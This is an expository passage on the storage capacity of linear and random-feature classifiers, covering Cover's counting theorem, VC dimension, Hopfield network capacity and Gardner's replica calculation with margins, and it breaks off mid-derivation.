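# Storage capacity of linear and random-feature classifiers

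## What storage capacity measures

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum. It multiplies each of N input numbers by an adjustable weight, adds the products, and outputs +1 or −1:

output = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N)

The best-known linear classifier is Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958. Many versions add a constant offset, called a bias, which can be treated as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1 and is counted among the N weights. The storage capacity of such a classifier is, roughly, the number of data points with arbitrary labels that it can fit without error. For random data and real-valued weights, this number is 2N. Thomas Cover derived it geometrically in 1965, and Elizabeth Gardner derived it again in the late 1980s with methods from statistical physics.

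Storage capacity can also be measured for some classifiers that are nonlinear in their raw inputs. A random-feature classifier passes D raw inputs through fixed nonlinear functions with random coefficients, called random features, and applies a trained linear classifier to the results. N is then the number of features, because the adjustable weights are attached to them, and D may be much smaller than N.

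A pattern is an input vector x with the label y, +1 or −1, that the classifier must give it. A weight vector w fits the pattern when y(w·x) is positive. If a single weight vector fits all P patterns, the patterns are linearly separable, so a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) separates the +1 points from the −1 points. The ratio P/N is the load, written α.

### Four points in the plane

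A classifier in the plane has two weights and a bias b, so N is 3. The corners of the unit square, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), can be labelled in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and a line can produce 14 of them (Friedland, Metere and Krell, 2018, *A Practical Approach to Sizing Neural Networks*). The two it cannot produce are the exclusive-or labelling, which gives +1 to a corner when exactly one of its coordinates is 1, and its negation.

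A linear classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b cannot compute exclusive-or. Classifying the two positive corners correctly requires w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which sum to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Classifying the two negative corners correctly requires b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which sum to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, contradicting the first sum.

A line in the plane can separate the two classes in all eight labellings of any three points that do not lie on one line. No set of four points allows this for all sixteen labellings. If the points form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross, as in a square, a line cannot separate one diagonal pair from the other, and if one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, a line cannot separate it from them. But a random labelling of the four corners of a square is separable with probability 7/8. Three is therefore the right answer if every labelling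 must be separable, but it seems low if an ordinary labelling is enough.

### VC dimension and storage capacity

Strictly defined, storage capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that can be arranged so that the classifier can produce every possible labelling of them. For a linear classifier with N weights, it equals N. Learning theorists use it to bound the error on new data, where they want a worst-case quantity.

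Storage capacity concerns typical points with a typical labelling. It is the load, α_c, at which the probability that a classifier can fit all the patterns drops from near one to near zero in large systems. Friedland and colleagues place storage capacity and VC dimension on a single curve, which shows the fraction of labellings a perceptron can produce as the number of points, P, grows. The curve stays at exactly 1 up to the VC dimension, P = N, and passes through one half at the storage capacity, P = 2N.

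For linear classifiers, this difference hardly depends on the choice of points. Linear classifiers can produce every labelling of any N points in general position, meaning that no N or fewer of them are linearly dependent. The whole factor of two comes from requiring nearly every labelling instead of every labelling. No other family of classifiers can have a wider gap. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a family with VC dimension d can produce at most about half the labellings of P points once P reaches 2d, and linear classifiers already reach this limit.

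A classifier can fit typical random labellings of a dataset even if its VC dimension is smaller than the dataset. For example, a linear classifier with 1,000 weights has a VC dimension of 1,000, but it will almost certainly fit 1,500 patterns with coin-flip labels. Fitting typical random labellings implies only that the VC dimension is at least about half the dataset's size. Friedland and colleagues therefore infer too much from experiments by Zhang and co-workers, in which neural networks learned randomly assigned labels perfectly, when they conclude that the networks' VC dimension exceeds the size of the dataset.

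### Why random labels, and why large systems

Random labels are assigned by fair coin flips, independently of the inputs. They are useful for measuring storage because they contain no regularity to generalise from. Knowing P − 1 of the labels does not help predict the last one, so a classifier that reproduces all P must have stored them.

If the labels came from a second linear classifier with hidden weights instead of coin flips, the first classifier could represent the rule behind them and fit any number of patterns, so the number it fits would not measure storage. Coin flips also make all 2^P labellings of P patterns equally likely, so the probability that the classifier can fit the labels is the number of separable labellings divided by 2^P. However, the resulting capacity is a poor predictor for natural data, whose labels are partly predictable.

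The decline from success to failure becomes steeper as N grows. With N = 3 and points in general position, the counting formula that Friedland and colleagues reproduce gives a success rate of 87.5 per cent at four points, 50 per cent at six and 14 per cent at nine. With N = 30 and the same three loads (40, 60 and 90 points), the rates are 99.9 per cent, 50 per cent and less than 0.1 per cent. With N in the thousands, the curve is close to a vertical step at load 2.

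For large N, whether any solution exists depends on the load and hardly at all on which patterns happen to be drawn, because of an averaging effect. Each new pattern rules out the weight vectors that misclassify it, which multiplies the remaining fraction of weight space by a factor below one. The logarithm of that fraction is therefore a sum of P contributions. This sum grows in proportion to N, while its random variation between datasets grows more slowly, so the logarithm divided by N is nearly the same for almost every dataset. Physicists call such a quantity self-averaging. Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, rely on this expectation when they treat the average over random patterns as a description of one typical sample.

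This is also why P and N have to grow together. If only N grows, the classifier can eventually learn every labelling, and if only P grows, it can learn almost none, so the limit is informative only when the ratio P/N is fixed. The limit also makes the arbitrary choice of cut-off unimportant. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (Tyulmankov, 2024) defines the perceptron's capacity as the largest number of points for which at least half the labellings are learnable, but in a large system a cut-off of 10 or 90 per cent would give the same load.

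### What one learning rule achieves

Both quantities so far concern which labellings some set of weights can produce. A learning rule chooses the weights, and a poor rule may miss solutions that exist. The resulting shortfall in capacity can be large, as in the Hopfield network, a model of associative memory from 1982.

The network consists of neurons with states +1 or −1, each joined to the others by adjustable couplings. A neuron updates by taking the sign of the weighted sum of the other neurons' states. To store a word, meaning one ±1 value for every neuron, the couplings must make it a fixed point: started in that word, no neuron changes. For any single neuron this is a linear classification problem. The other neurons' values are the inputs and its own value is the label. Storing P words therefore means solving one classification problem per neuron, each with P patterns, and if the network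 has N + 1 neurons each problem has N weights. (The literature calls the words themselves "patterns", which does no harm, since each word supplies each neuron with exactly one.)

Hopfield set the couplings by Hebb's rule, which strengthens the link between two neurons whenever a word gives them the same value and weakens it when their values differ:

J_ij = (1/N) × (sum over the stored words of sᵢsⱼ)

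When a stored word is presented to the network, its own contribution to the couplings gives each neuron an input signal of size 1 with the correct sign. The other P − 1 words add about NP random terms of size 1/N, which together act like Gaussian noise with variance P/N, the load. At a load of 0.14, the signal is about 2.7 standard deviations of the noise, so roughly 0.4 per cent of neurons start out with the wrong sign. These errors affect the inputs to other neurons, and whether they spread depends on the whole network.

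In *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) used methods from the physics of disordered magnets to show that below a load of about 0.14, the network has stable states almost fully correlated with the stored words. Tyulmankov gives the limit as 0.138N words, with fewer than 1.5 per cent of the bits wrong; a later refinement raised it to 0.144N. Beyond the limit, interference destroys all the memories at once, as Pham (2026) describes in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*.

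A network can store fewer words if it must recall them perfectly. For all N bits of a word to be right, the chance of an error in each bit, about e^(−N/2P), must fall below 1/N. This limits P to about N/(2 log N), an estimate that *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (2026) traces to Hopfield's noise argument. With N = 10,000, the limit is about 540 words, compared with about 1,400 if a few wrong bits are acceptable.

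The network can store more words than either of these numbers. Gardner found that the best choice of couplings can store 2N words, or 20,000 in the same example. The pseudo-inverse rule, which corrects for overlaps between the words, reaches N by Tyulmankov's account. The wiring is the same in all three cases. Papers on associative memory often give both 0.14 and 2, as *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) does. The fourteenfold difference will puzzle a reader who takes both for properties of "the Hopfield network".

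Hebb's rule loses so much capacity because it adds up one contribution per pattern without checking whether the patterns have become stable. The perceptron algorithm goes through the patterns repeatedly and changes the weights only after an error. For real-valued weights, this sort of correction works right up to the capacity limit. Each pattern confines the weights to one side of a plane, so the region that satisfies all the patterns is convex and has no separate pockets where the algorithm could get stuck. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, calls this a rather simple case, in which good algorithms can reach the limit.

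This comparison slightly favors the optimal couplings in one respect. A useful memory should recover a word from a damaged copy, but the set of damaged copies that lead back to the word (its basin of attraction) shrinks to nothing as the load approaches 2. Larger basins require each neuron to get its sign right by a margin, which lowers the capacity. The comparison also favors Hebb's rule in another respect, because its capacity of 0.14N allows some wrong bits in the recalled word, while the optimal 2N requires every bit to be correct.

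*Accuracy and capacity of Modern Hopfield networks with synaptic noise* (2025) cites a result that the capacity cannot exceed N however one defines the couplings. Abu-Mostafa and St. Jacques (1985) proved a bound of this kind in *Information capacity of the Hopfield model*. Their bound limits when every possible set of P words can be stored, so it is compatible with Gardner's capacity of 2N for *typical* words. The proof chooses P words that all differ from one another somewhere outside the first neuron, then lets the first neuron's values run through all 2^P combinations. That neuron has N adjustable numbers (N − 1 couplings and a threshold), so it cannot produce every combination once P exceeds N. This is the VC bound in another setting.

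### Counting in bits

A cruder argument limits every learner, linear or not. P random binary labels carry P bits of information, and no code can compress them on average. Suppose a learner has W parameters and each holds b bits. It then has at most 2^(bW) different settings, and on a given list of P inputs each setting produces one labelling. Out of 2^P labellings it can reach at most a fraction

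2^(bW) / 2^P = 2^(bW − P).

If P exceeds bW by only ten, a learner can fit fewer than one labelling in a thousand. So it can fit most labellings only if P is at most about bW. The argument does not depend on the architecture or training method, so it also holds for networks too complicated to analyse in any other way.

Friedland and colleagues, following David MacKay, describe the same situation as a communication channel. A sender trains a perceptron on the labels and transmits only its weights. A receiver who already has the inputs runs the perceptron on them to recover the labels. The weights must therefore hold at least as many bits as the receiver recovers.

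Krauth and Mézard apply this accounting to a network of N neurons whose couplings can only be +1 or −1. The couplings hold N² bits in all. Storing αN words of N bits each takes αN² bits, so α cannot exceed 1. This rules out the load of 2 that real-valued couplings reach.

The counting bound soon stops being informative as the weights gain precision. A linear classifier with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has a counting bound of 32,000 patterns but a capacity of about 2,000. For real-valued weights, b is infinite and the bound excludes nothing. A better argument of the same kind could not fill the gap, because some learners with a single real parameter have no capacity limit. For example, the classifier sign(sin(ωx)) can give almost any list of distinct numbers any labelling, given the right ω. Longer lists require more digits of ω, and those digits hold the extra bits.

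In a linear classifier, extra digits do not help in this way. Abu-Mostafa and St. Jacques noted that a real-valued coupling could hold unlimited information if it could be read directly, but in practice only the neurons' behaviour can be observed. They counted networks as distinct only if they behaved differently on at least one possible state, and found an information capacity of order N³ bits, or about N bits per coupling. That is far above the two label bits per weight at a load of 2, but it counts behaviour over all 2^N states of the network, and most of it cannot be used to store random labels for a given list of inputs. For such a list, P patterns divide the space of weights into finitely many regions. All the weight vectors in a region produce the same labels, so the number of regions sets the capacity.

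## Counting the labellings a hyperplane can produce

Each input x cuts the space of N weights along the plane w·x = 0, which passes through the origin. Let C(P,N) be the number of regions that P inputs create, and so the number of labellings the classifier can produce.

Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, trace the counting formula to Jakob Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Ludwig Schläfli, who extended it to any number of dimensions. Several engineers had already applied it to linear classifiers when Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave a new proof that works directly with labellings. He also used it to derive a capacity of two patterns per weight, which Koford had conjectured and experiments by Koford and Brown had supported. The journal version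 appeared in 1965, and the result is now known as Cover's function-counting theorem.

With three weights, planes through the origin cut the surface of a sphere along great circles. Three circles in general position make 8 regions. A fourth circle crosses each of the first three at two opposite points, so the crossings divide it into six arcs. Each arc splits one region in two, which brings the total to 14. These regions correspond to the 14 labellings, out of 16, that a line can produce on the corners of a square. A fifth circle adds eight regions and a sixth adds ten, which brings the total to 22 and then 32. Six points have 64 labellings, so exactly half are separable at P = 6, twice the number of weights.

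### Adding one point

Cover's proof does the same thing in any dimension. It starts with P points in general position, which have C(P,N) separable labellings, and adds one more point, x′. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to x′ in at least one way, since a weight vector that produces it also labels x′. Some labellings can be extended with either label for x′, and the proof has to count those.

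A labelling of the old points can be extended with either label on the new point x′ exactly when some weight vector w produces that labelling and also satisfies w·x′ = 0, so that the separating hyperplane passes through x′. Adding a small enough positive multiple of x′ to such a w gives the new point the label +1 without changing the old labels, and subtracting the same multiple gives it −1, again without changing them.

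For the converse, suppose that one weight vector fits the old points and gives x′ the label +1, while another fits them and gives x′ the label −1. Every weighted average of these two vectors also fits the old points. As the average moves from the first vector to the second, its inner product with x′ goes from positive to negative, so for some average it is zero.

The weight vectors with w·x′ = 0 form a space of N − 1 dimensions. For these vectors, only the part of each old point perpendicular to x′ affects the output. The problem is now to classify P points with N − 1 weights, and the perpendicular parts are again in general position, so C(P,N−1) labellings extend both ways. They count twice and the others once:

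C(P+1,N) = C(P,N) + C(P,N−1)

A single point can have either label, so C(1,N) = 2 whenever N is at least 1. With no weights the output is always zero, so C(P,0) = 0. These starting values determine all the rest:

| Weights | P = 1 | P = 2 | P = 3 | P = 4 | P = 5 | P = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| N = 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| N = 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 22 | 32 |
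| N = 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 30 | 52 |

Each entry is the sum of its left-hand neighbour and the entry directly above that neighbour. For example, 52 is 30 plus 22.

Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019), in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, solve the recurrence by counting paths through this table. A path starts in the first column, where every entry is 2, and takes P − 1 steps to the right. At each step it either stays in its row or moves down one row. A path that starts k rows above row N must move down at exactly k of its P − 1 steps, and it can choose those steps in binom(P−1, k) ways, the number of ways to pick k things out of P − 1. The possible starting rows run from N up to 1, so k runs from 0 to N − 1:

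C(P,N) = 2 Σ_{k=0}^{N−1} binom(P−1, k)

For N = 3 and P = 6 this gives 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32, which matches the count from the great circles. When P is at most N, the sum includes every binomial coefficient, so C(P,N) = 2^P and every labelling is separable.

The proof relies on changing the weights by arbitrarily small amounts, so it does not apply to classifiers whose weights can only be +1 or −1.

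### Coin flips and the width of the transition

Dividing C(P,N) by the 2^P possible labellings gives the probability that random labels are separable:

Σ_{k=0}^{N−1} binom(P−1, k) / 2^(P−1)

The separable fraction is also the probability that P − 1 flips of a fair coin give at most N − 1 heads. At P = 2N there are 2N − 1 flips, so exactly one of heads and tails comes up at most N − 1 times. By symmetry, heads and tails are equally likely to be the one that does, so the separable fraction at P = 2N is exactly one half for every N.

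The coins are easier to explain for one special set of points, and the theorem lets us choose it because the count is the same for all points in general position. We can turn each of P different numbers t into the input vector (1, t, t², …, t^(N−1)). The classifier's weighted sum is then a polynomial in t of degree at most N − 1. A nonzero polynomial of this degree has at most N − 1 roots, which also guarantees that the points are in general position.

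In order of increasing t, the labels can change at most N − 1 times, because the polynomial has at most N − 1 real roots and changes sign only at a root. Any labelling with at most N − 1 changes is possible, because we can place a root in each gap between neighbouring points where the label changes. If the labels are random, each of the P − 1 gaps has a change with probability one half, independently of the others, so the number of changes has the same distribution as the number of heads in P − 1 fair coin flips.

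Cover stated the result as a waiting time. If random patterns arrive one at a time until the classifier can no longer fit them all, the number it could fit has the same distribution as the number of fair-coin flips needed to get N heads. The mean is 2N, the capacity given in the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), and the standard deviation is √(2N).

So the transition from success to failure has a width of order √N patterns. For large systems the bell curve gives a good approximation to the coin-flip sum, and the separable fraction is about

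Φ((2N − P)/√P),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives an equivalent formula and plots it against the exact count for three values of N.

As N grows, the transition from separable to inseparable labels spans more patterns but a smaller fraction of the capacity. With N = 100, random labels are separable with a probability of about 93 per cent at 180 patterns, 50 per cent at 200 and 9 per cent at 220. The probability falls from 90 to 10 per cent over about 36 patterns, or 18 per cent of the capacity. With N = 10,000, the same fall takes about 360 patterns, which is less than 2 per cent of the capacity of 20,000.

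The counting method has the advantage of giving an exact formula for small systems. Rotondo and colleagues point out that methods from statistical physics, such as the one Gardner used to recover the same limit from a volume in weight space, typically apply only in infinitely many dimensions.

The recurrence also shows that fitting a set of random patterns often leaves the next label undetermined. Of the C(P,N) separable labellings, C(P,N−1) allow either label for a new point. With N = 100 and P = 200, that is about 89 per cent. In large systems the share stays close to 1 up to load α = 2 and then falls as 1/(α − 1), so it is one half at load 3. Cover used this result to correct a common belief that a large number of training patterns would determine a classifier's response to a new one. For random labels, the probability of an ambiguous response remains high even at loads where the training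 set is unlikely to be separable.

### What the theorem requires of the inputs

The theorem requires only that the inputs be in general position. They can form tight clusters, have a few very large entries or lie along a single curve, like the powers of t above. The number of separable labellings is the same for every such set, so all the randomness in the capacity of 2N comes from the labels.

Cover notes that inputs drawn independently from a probability distribution are in general position with probability one if and only if every hyperplane through the origin has probability zero. Any distribution with a density meets this condition. A distribution over inputs with only a few possible values may not, because the same input, or its negative, can be drawn twice.

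J. G. Wendel had published an equivalent result about unlabelled points in 1962. He showed that P random points on a sphere in N dimensions all lie in one hemisphere with probability C(P,N)/2^P. For four random points on a sphere in three dimensions, this probability is 14/16, the same as the probability that a random labelling of a square's corners is separable.

Reflecting every input labelled −1 through the origin turns one problem into the other, because the condition for fitting a pattern, y(w·x) > 0, is the same as w·(yx) > 0. The patterns are therefore separable exactly when all the inputs, after these reflections, lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. Wendel's argument, as Cover and Efron describe it, runs in the opposite direction. If reflecting any of the random points leaves their joint distribution unchanged, all 2^P combinations of reflections are equally likely,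 and C(P,N) of them put the points in one half-space.

Wendel's version needs an assumption about the distribution of the points, because the points must provide the random signs that the labels provide in Cover's version. If the points cluster around the north pole, they will almost always lie in one hemisphere. With random labels, the capacity for the same clustered points is again 2N.

### Dependent inputs and the bias

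Real data are often not in general position. For instance, some pixels near the border may be zero in every image of a dataset, so their weights never affect the output. More generally, if the inputs span only r dimensions, only the part of the weight vector inside that span matters. The classifier can then produce C(P,r) labellings instead of C(P,N), provided the inputs are in general position within their span. If 200 of a classifier's 1,000 input pixels are always zero, its capacity is at most 1,600 patterns instead of 2,000.

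*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) also covers inputs that are not in general position even within their span. Let s be the largest number such that every s of the inputs are linearly independent. If 1 ≤ s < r, the number of separable labellings lies strictly between C(P,s) and C(P,r).

For example, a linear classifier with a bias can produce 12 labellings of four points in the plane when exactly three of them lie on one line. Including the bias, there are three weights, so r = 3 and s = 2, and the count must lie between 8 and 14. The middle of the three collinear points cannot have the opposite label from both its neighbours, which rules out two of the eight labellings of those three points. The fourth point can have either label with each of the remaining six, which gives 12.

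The rank alone can be a very poor guide to the number of labellings. Häberle and Bölcskei consider P points on two lines through the origin of a plane, classified without a bias. The rank is 2, so points in general position would allow 2P labellings. Here the classifier can produce only 4, however many points there are, because on each line all points on one side of the origin must share a label and those on the other side must have the opposite label.

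Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, describe the threshold of 2N as independent of the data distribution if the data have full rank, with the rank replacing the dimension otherwise. Full rank is not quite enough to guarantee this threshold. For example, a dataset can have N inputs, one along each coordinate axis, and N/2 more that repeat half of those directions at other lengths. The rank is N and the load is only 1.5, but inputs in the same direction must get the same label, so random labels are separable with probability 2^(−N/2).

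For data made up of several low-dimensional pieces, such as a union of subspaces, Häberle and Bölcskei find a capacity of twice the smallest dimension that any piece spans. Their definition requires at least half of all labellings to be separable for almost every choice of points, including choices where every point lies in the piece with the smallest span. A dataset spread over all the pieces can have half its labellings separable with more points than this. The number of dimensions a piece spans can be much larger than its own dimension. For example, the curve of powers of t is one-dimensional but spans all N dimensions, so its capacity is 2N.

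The same count applies to a classifier with a bias if the bias is treated as one more weight. With D raw inputs and a bias, N = D + 1 and the capacity is 2(D + 1), which is two patterns more than without the bias. This increase is negligible only when D is large. For four points in the plane, lines through the origin can produce at most 8 labellings, while lines in any position can produce 14.

With a bias, general position requires that no D + 1 of the points lie on a common hyperplane, whether or not it passes through the origin. A bias can also remove some dependence. For example, the inputs x and 2x must share a label without a bias, but can have different labels with one. Any remaining dependence can only lower the count, and *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) uses the formula with N = D + 1 as an upper bound for any set of P points in D dimensions.

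### Equations and inequalities

A common way to train a linear classifier is least squares, which chooses the weights that minimise the sum of the squared differences between w·x and the label y. The sum is zero only if w·x = y for every pattern, which gives P equations in N unknowns. If the inputs are in general position, the equations have a solution for every list of labels when P ≤ N. If the inputs come from a distribution with a density, the equations almost never have a solution when P = N + 1. The limit for least squares is therefore P = N, half the capacity for classification, and for such inputs it is sharp even in a small system.

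Both thresholds have the same geometric explanation. The P weighted sums are the coordinates of a point in P-dimensional space, and as the weights vary, this point moves over an N-dimensional subspace. Fitting the labels exactly requires the subspace to contain the point whose coordinates are the labels. Classifying correctly only requires it to reach the orthant (the higher-dimensional equivalent of a quadrant) where every coordinate has the right sign. Cover's report also includes the theorem in this form: an N-dimensional subspace in general position passes through C(P,N) of the 2^P orthants. With one weight and two patterns, the subspace is a line through the origin of a plane. It passes through two of the four quadrants, but contains the point (1, 1) only if its slope is 1.

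The least-squares error grows smoothly once P exceeds N. The best fit is the projection of the list of labels onto the subspace. Projecting a random list from P dimensions onto N keeps a fraction N/P of its squared length on average, and the rest is the error. Gerace and colleagues, who include a factor of ½ in the loss, prove that the loss per pattern approaches ½(1 − N/P) in large systems for inputs drawn from a mixture of Gaussian clouds. At load 2 the loss is ¼, half that of a classifier that outputs zero for every input.

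They also trained linear classifiers on three standard image collections, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10, with random labels in place of the true ones. They first passed the images through fixed transformations, partly because raw images with constant pixels may not have full rank. The squared loss began to rise above zero at load 1. The hinge loss, which penalises a pattern only if it is on the wrong side of the hyperplane or too close to it, began to rise above zero at load 2. Both curves were indistinguishable from those for Gaussian inputs, so these images evidently had none of the repeated directions that break the rule.

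Between loads 1 and 2, least squares misclassifies some patterns that other weights would classify correctly. In a large system with Gaussian inputs, the fitted output for each pattern is N/P times the correct label, plus noise with variance (N/P)(1 − N/P). At load 1.5, the correct part is about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the noise, so roughly 8 per cent of the outputs have the wrong sign. With 1,000 weights and 1,500 random patterns, least squares therefore gets about 120 labels wrong, although weights that classify every pattern correctly almost certainly exist and the perceptron algorithm would eventually find them.

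## Gardner's calculation and the price of a margin

Cover's count gives the number of labellings a linear classifier can produce, but a weight vector that labels every input correctly may still leave some so close to the hyperplane that a slight disturbance would change their labels. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner calculated what fraction of all weight vectors fit a given set of random patterns with a margin of at least κ on every pattern. The capacity is the load at which this fraction falls to zero.

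### The volume of solutions

Multiplying w by a positive number leaves all the labels unchanged, so Gardner fixed its length at √N. The possible weight vectors then form a sphere in N dimensions. The inputs have independent random components with mean 0 and variance 1. The stability of a pattern is

Δ = y(w·x)/√N,

which is the distance from the input to the hyperplane, with a minus sign if the input is on the wrong side. If the weights are independent of the pattern, Δ is a standard Gaussian variable, so κ = 1 means a margin of one standard deviation.

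A margin protects against noise. Suppose the inputs are ±1 and each component flips with probability 5 per cent. A pattern's stability then shrinks on average to 90 per cent of its original value and gains noise with standard deviation 0.44. A pattern with stability 1 gets the wrong label about 2 per cent of the time, and one with stability 0.5 about 15 per cent of the time.

Each pattern rules out the part of the sphere where Δ is less than κ. The Gardner volume V is the fraction of the sphere that remains after all P patterns. With κ = 0, each pattern removes a hemisphere, leaving one of the regions that Cover counted. A positive margin also removes the part of that region near its boundary.

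The mean of V is easy to calculate but is a poor guide to its value for a typical dataset. With κ = 0, any given weight vector fits P random labels with probability 2^(−P), so the mean of V is exactly 2^(−P) at every load. The mean therefore stays positive even beyond load 2, where V is zero for almost every large dataset. Even below that load, a few datasets with unusually large V can dominate the mean.

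Gardner therefore averaged ln V, which is self-averaging. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025) note in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks* that averaging V itself, which is easier, still gives an upper bound, because the average of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average.

### Copies and their overlap

Averaging a logarithm directly is difficult. The replica method, which Gardner took from the theory of disordered magnets, starts from the identity

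⟨ln V⟩ = lim_{n→0} (⟨Vⁿ⟩ − 1)/n,

where the angle brackets denote an average over random patterns. For a whole number n, Vⁿ is the probability that n weight vectors, chosen independently from the sphere, all fit the same patterns. These n vectors are the copies, or replicas. Malatesta (2023), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, sets out the full calculation, which becomes shorter if we treat the stabilities as Gaussian from the start.

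For fixed copies w¹, …, wⁿ, a random pattern has n stabilities, one for each copy. In a large system they are jointly Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between copies a and b is their overlap,

q_ab = (wᵃ·wᵇ)/N.

The overlap is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Let p(q) be the probability that all n stabilities are at least κ for a single pattern. The patterns are independent, so the copies fit all P of them with probability p(q)^P. This probability depends only on the overlaps, not on the individual patterns.

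Some overlaps are much more common than others. Two random vectors on a high-dimensional sphere are almost perpendicular, and the share of n-tuples with a given matrix of overlaps is proportional to about (det q)^(N/2). Combining the two factors gives

⟨Vⁿ⟩ ≈ ∫ exp{N[½ ln det q + α ln p(q)]} dq.

For large N, the integral depends almost entirely on the overlaps that make the exponent largest. The determinant factor is larger when the copies point in different directions, while the pattern factor is larger when they point in similar directions, because similar copies tend to classify the same patterns correctly.

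The next step is an assumption called replica symmetry, that every pair of copies has the same overlap q. Each stability is then √q t + √(1−q) z, where t is a standard Gaussian variable common to all the copies and z is an independent one for each copy. Given t, a copy reaches the margin with probability Φ((√q t − κ)/√(1−q)). Letting n go to zero gives

⟨ln V⟩/N = min over q of { α ∫ φ(t) ln Φ((√q t − κ)/√(1−q)) dt + ½ ln(1−q) + q/(2(1−q)) },

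where φ is the standard normal density. The maximum has turned into a minimum because the number of pairs of copies, n(n−1)/2, is negative when n lies between 0 and 1. This shows how far the method is from a proof: it derives a formula for whole numbers of copies and then applies it to a fraction of a copy.

The value of q at the minimum is the typical overlap between two weight vectors picked at random from those that fit the patterns. With no patterns, q is 0. At zero margin, q reaches 0.5 at a load of about 0.84, where two typical solutions are 60 degrees apart. It reaches 0.9 at a load of about 1.70, where they are 26 degrees apart. Malatesta finds that, at a fixed load, solutions with a larger margin are exponentially rarer and lie closer together.

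The case q = 0.5 also shows how far the mean volume can be from the typical one. With κ = 0, the integral in the formula is exactly −1 here, because Φ(t) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The typical volume is about e^(−0.69N), while the mean is about e^(−0.58N). With 100 weights and 84 patterns, the mean is more than 30,000 times the typical volume.

### The capacity at a given margin

As the load rises, the solutions draw together and q approaches 1. To find where it gets there, write δ for 1 − q and let δ become small. If t is greater than κ, the logarithm of Φ is close to zero. If t is less than κ, it is close to −(κ−t)²/(2δ). The largest terms in the formula are then

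(1/2δ) × [1 − α ∫_{−∞}^{κ} (κ−t)² φ(t) dt].

When the bracket is positive, this expression grows without limit as δ goes to zero, so the minimum lies at some q below 1 and the volume is positive, though exponentially small. When the bracket is negative, the expression goes to minus infinity, and no solutions remain. The capacity is the load at which the bracket is zero. Replacing t by −t gives the usual form:

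α_c(κ) = 1 / ∫_{−κ}^{∞} (t+κ)² φ(t) dt = 1 / [(1+κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)].

At κ = 0, the denominator is ½ and the capacity is 2, as Cover found. At κ = 0.5, the denominator is 1.25 × 0.691 + 0.5 × 0.352 = 1.040, which gives a capacity of 0.96. At κ = 1, the denominator is 2 × 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.925, and the capacity is 0.52. The last column of the table uses a result from the cavity derivation below.

| Margin κ | Capacity α_c | Share of patterns exactly at the margin, at capacity |
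|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1.47 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 84% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 98% |

The capacity falls fastest when the margin κ is small. Near zero, it drops by about 3.2 for each unit of κ, so a margin of 0.1 reduces the number of patterns that can be stored by nearly 15 per cent. For large margins, the capacity is close to 1/(1+κ²).

Unlike the zero-margin capacity, the capacity at a nonzero margin depends on how the inputs are distributed, because stretching the inputs in some directions changes their distances from a hyperplane. If the input components are independent, only their mean and variance matter in a large system, because each stability is a sum of many small terms.

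The formula also gives the largest margin available at a given load. With 1,000 weights, the best margin is about 3.0 for 100 patterns, 1.03 for 500, 0.47 for 1,000 and 0.19 for 1,500. A simpler method gives every pattern the same stability by solving P equations, as least squares does below load 1. For Gaussian inputs, the resulting margin is √(1/α − 1). This is also about 3.0 at load 0.1, and at load 0.5 it is 1.00, slightly below the best possible. At load 1 it falls to zero, while the best margin is still 0.47.

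Searching for the largest margin later became a standard method in machine learning, the support vector machine. Isabelle Guyon and her colleagues invented it at Bell Labs. Loureiro quotes her recollection that minover, a margin-maximising algorithm by the physicists Krauth and Mézard, had caught her attention before she joined the lab.

### Adding one pattern and one weight

The cavity method gives the same formula without replicas, by comparing a large system with one that has an extra pattern or an extra weight. Mézard applied it to Gardner's problem in *The space of interactions in neural networks*. Clark and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems*, shortened the argument by following only the weight vector with the largest margin, which is the only solution left at capacity.

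The maximum-margin vector is a weighted sum of the patterns:

w = (1/√N) Σ c_μ y_μ x_μ.

The coefficients c_μ are never negative, and c_μ is positive only if pattern μ lies exactly at the margin. Deleting patterns further from the hyperplane would not change w.

A new random pattern is independent of the existing weights, so its initial stability t is a standard Gaussian variable. If t is at least κ, the weights don't change. Otherwise they must change until the new pattern's stability is exactly κ. But the patterns already at the margin must stay there, so giving the new pattern a coefficient c raises its stability by only Sc, where S is between 0 and 1. Reaching κ therefore requires c = (κ−t)/S.

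Next, add one random component to every input, along with a new weight. The weight is a sum of P random terms, reduced by the same factor S because the coefficients of the old patterns adjust to its presence. Its mean square is therefore S²α⟨c²⟩, which must equal 1, the mean square of all the other weights. Substituting c makes S cancel, leaving

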